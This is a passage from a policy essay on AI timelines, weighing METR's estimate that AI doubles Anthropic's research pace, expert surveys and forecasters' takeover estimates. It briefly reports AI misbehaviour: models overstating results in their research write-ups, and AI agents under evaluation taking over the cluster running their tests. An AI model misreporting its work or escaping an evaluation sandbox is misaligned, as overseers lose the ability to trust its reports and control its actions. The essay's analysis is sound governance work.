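The scenario was also wrong on several points that matter for governance. In it, China's government had merged the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring chips by mid-2026, but the group sees no sign that this has happened. The scenario's leading American company could protect itself against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, while the group thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against their own AI agents. The group considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen to measure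 this showed no increase. The group was about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind and that China would have about 12% of the world's AI compute.

### What the forecasts assume about slowdowns

Since August, the AI Futures Project has estimated when each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible. The November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they may not hold if governments slow development. Before August, the group's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the authors assumed they did not. A small part of the change from one forecast to the next may therefore come from a change in what the group was estimating.

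The assumption suits a government that wants to know how long it can wait, since it needs the date that applies if nobody slows AI down. But the government's own actions can change that date. Suppose a treaty takes 15 months to bring into force, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would otherwise arrive in 12 months. If a temporary limit on compute halved the speed of progress from month 6, the remaining six months of progress would take 12 months, and the milestone would move to month 18, three months after the treaty took effect. In August the group changed its model to simulate individual training runs, partly to estimate the effect of such limits.

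The assumption also means that the actual chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 is lower than the forecasters' figure, because somebody may slow development. A government that postponed its own measures for this reason would be relying on someone else to slow development first.

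## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Most of the trends used so far come from years in which people did nearly all AI research. If AI now speeds up that research, extending those trends gives closing dates that are too late. A dangerous capability that was four years away at the old pace is two years away at twice the pace. A government that needs 30 months to act would then be six months late, although it would have had 18 months to spare at the old pace.

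### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The work was equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

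Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past estimates of algorithmic progress, training compute, headcounts, surveys of how much AI helps each team, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

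Including unreleased models changes the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, made without the newest models, put progress at about 1.7 times the old pace, compared with 1.9 when they are included.

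### Twice the old pace, within wide limits

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade. Most, but not all, of the team agreed on the figure, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

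On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure is the part of the evidence that outsiders can see.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it accounts only for error in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

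When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Because the speedup is a ratio, it depends on the earlier pace. If the true pace before October 2025 was a quarter higher than measured, the speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

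### Why more compute does not explain it

Anthropic trains its models with more compute every year, but the trend from before October 2025 already includes such growth. Compute could make the line steeper only if it grew faster than before. METR had seen the training records and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the scores differently, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump reduces the speedup to about 1.4. This is a good objection to the public graph, because a single jump can look like a steeper trend when few models follow it. The newer unreleased models weaken the objection, since they stayed on the steeper line.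 METR also relied on other evidence, most of which is secret.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The AI Futures Project used that figure in its November forecasts.

This guess is much less certain than the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They think much of the speedup may reflect faster growth in inputs, including spending, but they do not settle how large AI's share was.

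The case that AI caused the acceleration rests partly on timing, since the line steepened at about the time that Claude, Anthropic's AI, became able to write code for hours without help. A burst of hiring or a single discovery could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez argues that neither explains why it has lasted. But timing alone is weak evidence. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in earlier data coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so progress can speed up without AI doing the research.

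AI has mostly helped people work faster. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that this might change. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Rodriguez, AI did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision.

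### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose where they depended on removed evidence, but it accepts that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should.

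Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them could bring some closing dates forward. That is a reason to keep them from competitors but not from governments, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report.

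Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The secrecy has already affected a safety commitment. Anthropic planned to have much stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. In August it published a report saying that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a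 filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. A law with a similar trigger would face the same difficulty, because reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

### Doubled pace and self-sustaining acceleration

If the pace of progress doubles and then holds steady, every ten years' worth of progress at the old pace takes five years. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling of the pace takes less time than the last, even if nobody adds chips or staff. Rodriguez describes a case where two years' worth of progress takes one year, the next two years' worth takes six months, the next three months, and the next six weeks. If the halving never stopped, unlimited progress would fit into two years, so something would have to stop it eventually. It matters for governance whether the halving stops before or after AI reaches a dangerous capability.

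An average over one year cannot show whether the pace was steady or rising. An average of 1.9 could come from a steady pace of 1.9 or from one that rose evenly from 1.3 to 2.5. In the following year, the steady pace would bring the equivalent of 1.9 years of progress at the old pace, while the rising one would bring 3.1 years if it kept climbing at the same rate.

METR looked for limits that might stop the pace from rising, such as shortages of data, of compute for training and experiments, or of new algorithmic ideas. It found no significant evidence that any of them would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Twelve months is also too short to include the spending limit that Epoch AI expects to slow the growth of leading developers' compute a few years from now.

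### Tests in which AI does research alone

Self-sustaining acceleration would be more likely if AI could do research without people. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised. Neither model had seen the human method, and each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether they could have invented it.

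*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers judged the results and rejected both.

The sample is very small, with one training method and two research questions, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. The results do not contradict METR's finding that AI mainly speeds up human researchers, but they show why the acceleration might not sustain itself. If people still have to choose the ideas and catch inflated claims, the time they have for checking limits the speed of research, however many experiments AI can run.

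### Short tasks inside AI companies

Naam argues that forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He relies on internal records from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September, OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates for January to July on internal tasks of different lengths, and it published an update in November. Google DeepMind has released a similar chart for a single period.

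Naam finds that AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, at an 80% success rate. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Time horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

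Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten would leave gaps of about 3-fold and 4-fold. A constant gap also delays a forecast by only a fixed amount. If time horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of 20 months, and a 3.3-fold gap a delay of seven months.

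A growing gap would be more serious, because real ability would then be doubling more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Naam finds that this happened at OpenAI between June and October. Four months is a short time, though, and the tasks may have changed, since researchers tend to give a better AI harder and messier work. Monthly measurements of AI performance on a fixed set of real tasks would be useful.

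A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* supports Naam's broader point. When recent AI agents wrote code that passed a standard benchmark's tests, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Anthropic's index has the same weakness as the benchmark, because it consists largely of tasks with checkable answers.

Still, AI could double the pace of research even if it can do only short tasks. A researcher who gives AI a hundred ten-minute jobs a day may get much more done, even if AI could not complete a week-long project. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against forecasts of full automation in 2027 than against METR's estimate of the present speedup. His evidence also comes from different companies than METR's estimate does.

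### Why self-reported speedups are weak evidence

In October, Anthropic staff reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. They had reported half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures come from informal emoji polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Earlier in 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If the same relation holds for larger gains, making researchers 12 times as productive would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and they would have to be about four times as productive to produce the 1.7-fold speedup that METR's figures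 imply.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The answers differ because AI encourages people to do things that weren't worth the time before. A researcher might use AI to build, in an hour, an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but the dashboard may not matter much.

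METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered its early 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven people who reported gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

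Experiments can understate the benefit of AI. METR (2026) thought that its second trial, with 57 developers, probably did so, because those with the most to gain from AI tended to drop out. The true gain probably lies between what the trial measured and what people report, which is a wide range.

A poor survey is also weak evidence that AI contributes little. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because it had few respondents, questionable framing and too few answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR reported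 such an acceleration.

Counting output doesn't rely on people's memory, but it can miss changes in quality. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies researchers are more than twice as productive, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if a researcher's output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double that output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

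### From a pace to a date

METR's estimate can be combined with the formula for the life of a compute threshold. With training compute growing 4× a year and algorithms improving 3×, effective compute grows 12× a year. At twice that pace, it grows 144× a year (12 × 12). If training compute still grows 4×, algorithms have to improve 36× a year. This assumes that benchmark progress tracks the logarithm of effective compute. The results below are for a capability that needs 1,000 times the compute of an unmonitored actor whose stock of chips doesn't grow.

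| Pace relative to the old one | Algorithmic progress per year | Threshold life |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3× | 6.3 years |
| 1.3× | 6× | 3.7 years |
| 2× | 36× | 1.9 years |
| 3× | 432× | 1.1 years |

The last row is hard to believe. If the index were rising three times as fast, some of the rise would probably come from training on tasks that can be graded, and that training would not reduce the compute needed for every dangerous capability.

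The table also assumes that the unmonitored actor has Anthropic's methods. That actor would have to wait until someone leaked, published or rediscovered them, so a threshold aimed at small hidden clusters may last longer than the table suggests. This delay doesn't help a measure that has to be in force before a leading company trains a dangerous model, so for that measure the pace of the fastest company matters more than the 1.4 that METR found across all developers.

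None of these measurements shows how far away a dangerous capability is. If it was three years away at the old pace in October 2026, it would arrive in 28 months at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months at twice the pace and 12 months at three times. If it was instead one to five years away, it would arrive in 6 to 30 months at twice the pace. Uncertainty about the distance therefore affects the date more than uncertainty about the pace.

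Measuring the pace takes time too. METR published its findings 12 weeks after it began work. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in almost half a year. A government that plans to wait for such an assessment before acting should add the time it takes to its lead time.

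## Surveys of experts and the disagreement among forecasters

Forecasters have to judge how far AI is from a dangerous capability because nobody can measure the distance directly. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, and the answers range from next year to the twenty-second century. Part of that range comes from the wording of the questions, and the rest comes from disagreement about what holds back AI research and how quickly society adopts the results.

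### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described much the same path to it, in which AI gets better at coding, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

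Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One company researcher was willing to put the path "on a calendar", reasoning that time horizons had been doubling every four months and that a horizon of 40 hours seemed about five doublings away. At that rate, it would arrive 20 months after the interview, in spring 2027.

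These counts are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% accepted. They found ten of the 25 participants through acquaintances and recommendations, and another seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so people who already thought about runaway AI were more likely to be included. The counts also depend on how one interprets the transcripts. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use, but in the results section, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal.

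That question matters for governance because an AI used only inside the company that built it could pass a milestone without outsiders noticing. Partly for this reason, almost all the interviewees wanted more transparency. They were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One forecaster pointed out that the more concretely a law defines such a limit, the less closely that limit matches the danger. A researcher who had left a leading company worried that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

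### How wording changes the answer

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts about AI roughly once a month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) received responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and 1,022 members of the public.

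An early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario matched reality best. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and corrected this after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected. The expected share of the panel choosing a scenario can be very different from the probability of that scenario. A panellist might be certain that the outcome will lie between moderate and rapid but slightly nearer to moderate, and therefore expect 60% of colleagues to choose moderate and 40% to choose rapid. That answer does not mean the panellist sees a 40% chance of rapid progress.

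Small changes in the milestone can matter even more. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some answered questions about tasks and others about occupations.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the two rows should show nearly the same dates. Their median dates are 69 years apart, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date. The 10% dates differ by only ten years, so a government that plans around the 10% date is less affected by how the question was worded.

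Forecasts about mathematics are also hard to compare because the survey questions differ. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving it. A solution by a mathematician who relied heavily on AI would count under LEAP's question but not under the first survey's.

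Public forecasting platforms have the same difficulty with definitions, and their estimates have changed a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the average Metaculus estimate of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five within four years. It compares five groups of experts and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years, but that none of their forecasts seems especially reliable. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, which is a reason to prepare for it but not an estimate of its probability.

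### What the main forecasters believe

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) explains that by a takeover he means, for example, AI overpowering governments and making decisions that humans used to make.

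In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. Dividing one figure by the other would not show how dangerous he thinks superintelligence is, because only the takeover estimate allows for a slowdown. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives roughly even odds of takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

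Christiano argues for acting now because the opportunity to slow down may not last. If a company tried to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion, someone might already have stolen its models or methods, and a rival could then carry on without it. He therefore wants companies to secure their systems before they make further progress on algorithms. He said of their current work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

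Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives about a 60% chance that AI will train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026) lists the forecast among the topics of a May discussion. Clark's milestone does not depend on whether people would lose control of the successor.

**Dwarkesh Patel** shortened his forecast in autumn 2026. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

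Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo, who discusses this with him in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed on more than their host had expected, including that the world needs a plan and that antagonising China is unwise if a global treaty may be necessary.

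Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a single date. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to reorganise their work around those products each take time. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They think restricting who may have advanced AI would concentrate power, and they prefer policies that make society more resilient.

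Four of these forecasters gave probabilities for different periods. Assuming a constant risk over time makes the probabilities comparable, although none of the forecasters thinks the risk is constant.

| Forecaster | Event | Stated chance | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows development | About 1 in 3 within a year | 33% |
| Clark | AI trains its successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 | 29% |
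| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion beyond human experts | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 28% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion beyond human experts | About 20% before 2029 | 10% |

The first three rows cover different events, so they agree less than they seem to. But Erdil and Kokotajlo forecast the same event, and the yearly probability for Erdil, the sceptic, is more than a third of the lowest one consistent with Kokotajlo's view. Comparing their median dates makes the disagreement look much larger.

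### Whether compute or labour limits research

Erdil traces most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano to the "software-only singularity", a self-sustaining acceleration that needs no extra chips and hardly any new data from the outside world. He thinks there is too little evidence to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance over three years.

The supply of chips might limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Suppose half of the time between advances goes into thinking and programming, and half into running experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming instantaneous, advances would come only twice as fast. To speed them up further, AI would have to reduce the time spent on experiments. If each advance also needed only a fifth as many experiments, advances would come ten times as fast with the same chips.

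Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, but some of those researchers saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve. Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more often short of compute, but replies that it also receives far more money and attention because automating it is a major goal of the leading companies. Patel argues from history that ideas can be scarcer than compute. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already published, though one example can't show how often this happens.

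The best evidence would come from a company that greatly increased its use of AI researchers without adding chips for experiments. If its models then improved much faster, Erdil would have reason to raise his 20%. If progress levelled off while the company kept adding AI researchers, Kokotajlo and Christiano would have reason to expect a later date. OpenAI may already be running something like this experiment. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from about $1,000 of internal AI use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Interpreting this increase would also require knowing how much faster OpenAI's models improved and how many chips it added for experiments.

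### Whether benchmark skill carries over to messy work

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work and saw nothing like the progress Patel had described. He largely accepts the observation, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. His argument only requires AI to become very good at AI research, which he thinks has unusually clear measures of success. A researcher can check how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. Improvements also tend to carry over to other tasks. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but the same design also worked for images.

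Cindy Wu, another critic, objects that most of the work is choosing a measure that AI cannot game, which requires data and test environments that turn vague aims into something a computer can score. Patel answers with a study he paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and AI-generated text, both of which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

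This is a reasonable answer for the first stage of training, where predicting text is the target. It is weaker for skills such as legal judgement, where Tadepalli suspects that useful data will be slow to collect. Epoch AI's test in October is also evidence against Patel's view, since models that had not seen the human training method performed far worse than it, even though they could measure their results.

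Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median is still 2040, so these achievements should not move it much, and they would not settle the dispute. A better test would be whether AI invents, by itself, a training method that improves models at work nobody had chosen as a target. Patel's side would have to reconsider if scores kept rising for another year or two while software maintainers still rejected half of the code that passes the tests.

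### Whether AI can acquire research taste

Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. A doctoral student explained that most ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable. Experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones, and machine learning models tend to learn what is typical. Two other interviewees thought that AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was discarding the bad ones.

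The better AI is at judging which research ideas to test, the less compute it needs. Suppose one idea in a thousand is a breakthrough, and an AI reviewer keeps 90% of breakthroughs. If it also keeps 5% of the other ideas, researchers have to run about 56 experiments per breakthrough, compared with about 12 if it keeps only 1%. Better judgment would partly make up for a shortage of chips, so forecasters who expect AI to acquire it soon should be less worried that compute will limit progress.

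Patel thinks AI companies need less originality than people assume. He compares AI research to the parts of mathematics where AI is already strong, in which persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields uncover results that people have missed. He quotes an essay in which Toby Ord writes that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about better models than new theory. He is probably right about the many small improvements that make training cheaper. But if progress also depends on occasional new approaches, AI that makes only the small improvements would speed up research for a while and then run short of ideas to refine.

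The interviewees suggested several observations that would change their minds. The doctoral student would be impressed by an AI that proposed a new post-training method and showed that it worked on a 30-billion-parameter model. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see AI get better at judging research ideas in fields it had not trained on. Someone who expects rapid automation should become more doubtful if AI ran ten times as many experiments but people still chose nearly all the ones that mattered.

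### Whether capability or diffusion sets the date

People who expect rapid progress in AI do not necessarily expect rapid economic change. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarises a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even in a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, only AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year. Klement suspects that the AI experts are optimistic partly out of self-interest, though they may also know more about the technology.

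These answers fit the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, but their opponents could still be right about the danger. Christiano worries that AI could get out of control while a company is still developing or testing it, before it has any customers. He points to the Hugging Face break-in, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation. He thinks the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main things missing were an ambition to take over and a tendency to see humans as obstacles.

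The relevant date depends on the governance measure. A limit on training, or a rule about securing a company's models, has to be in place before the capability exists, so slow adoption does not give officials more time. Rules on layoffs, or on how hospitals use AI, can wait until adoption is under way, and officials who wait will know more about what they are regulating. The pace of adoption also determines how soon a society becomes too dependent on AI to accept restraint.

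Narayanan and Kapoor would have reason to change their view if hospitals, banks and power companies let AI act unsupervised within a year or two of it becoming able to, or if a system that its developer had never released caused serious harm. Christiano and Kokotajlo would have reason to change theirs if AI outperformed experts for several years and people remained in control, even though its developers made no special effort to slow down.

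### The record of expert forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 is a useful test because it recorded many forecasts before ChatGPT appeared. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 169 people took part over four months, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' median answers were a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

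The Forecasting Research Institute published a first assessment of the tournament's accuracy in September 2025. The participants had greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress. The experts had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035, but an AI did so in July 2025.

Todd finds that the same error continued in later forecasts, including his own.

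| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
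| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical forecaster did worse. He says he erred partly because he did not know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misread low scores. Near the bottom of a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

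Forecasters sometimes overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* includes a benchmark on which they expected higher scores than models achieved. As Todd acknowledges, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. People who expected capabilities to improve slowly therefore have a bad record, much worse than that of people who expected the economy to change slowly.

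Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He maintains that this came true at Anthropic, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, judges the prediction clearly wrong because it did not come true elsewhere.

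In October 2026 an Anthropic employee told Patel that AI would beat humans at AI research within nine months. Todd's adjustment, which multiplies the predicted time by one to three, gives a range from July 2027 to January 2029. The adjustment is based on a few earlier predictions, mostly about easier milestones, so the true range should be wider.

Nobody can score long-range forecasts about superintelligence yet, and a good record of predicting benchmark scores does not prove that someone is right about it. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so fast progress on benchmarks is some evidence in their favour. But a forecaster who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters could have predicted every score correctly and still expect a late date.

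### Selection, shared circles and money

Leading AI companies attract people who already believe that AI will change everything, whom one interviewee called "deep believers". The companies also have to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Academics face the opposite pressure. One interviewee said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots, and another thought they might lose funding. Both groups have incentives to hold their views, so pointing to an incentive does not show who is right.

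Commercial interests also vary more than a division between sellers and sceptics suggests. Clark's company is about to list its shares, and *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) warns that the company benefits from appearing to accelerate. Christiano sits on the board of a company whose work he wants to slow down. Erdil, the most sceptical of the forecasters who give probabilities, works for one of the leading developers. Good Judgment, which represents superforecasters, has an interest in human forecasting. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to a summary of LEAP's results that called superforecasters "bullish" about AI overtaking them. In July 2026 an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had already drawn level, and in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan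 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Many of the people who expect rapid change talk to each other and react to the same events. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped research the essay in which Patel announced that he had changed his mind. Patel, Kokotajlo and Lifland all cited METR's report on Anthropic as a reason for their November views. If that report turns out to be wrong, all three will have made the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

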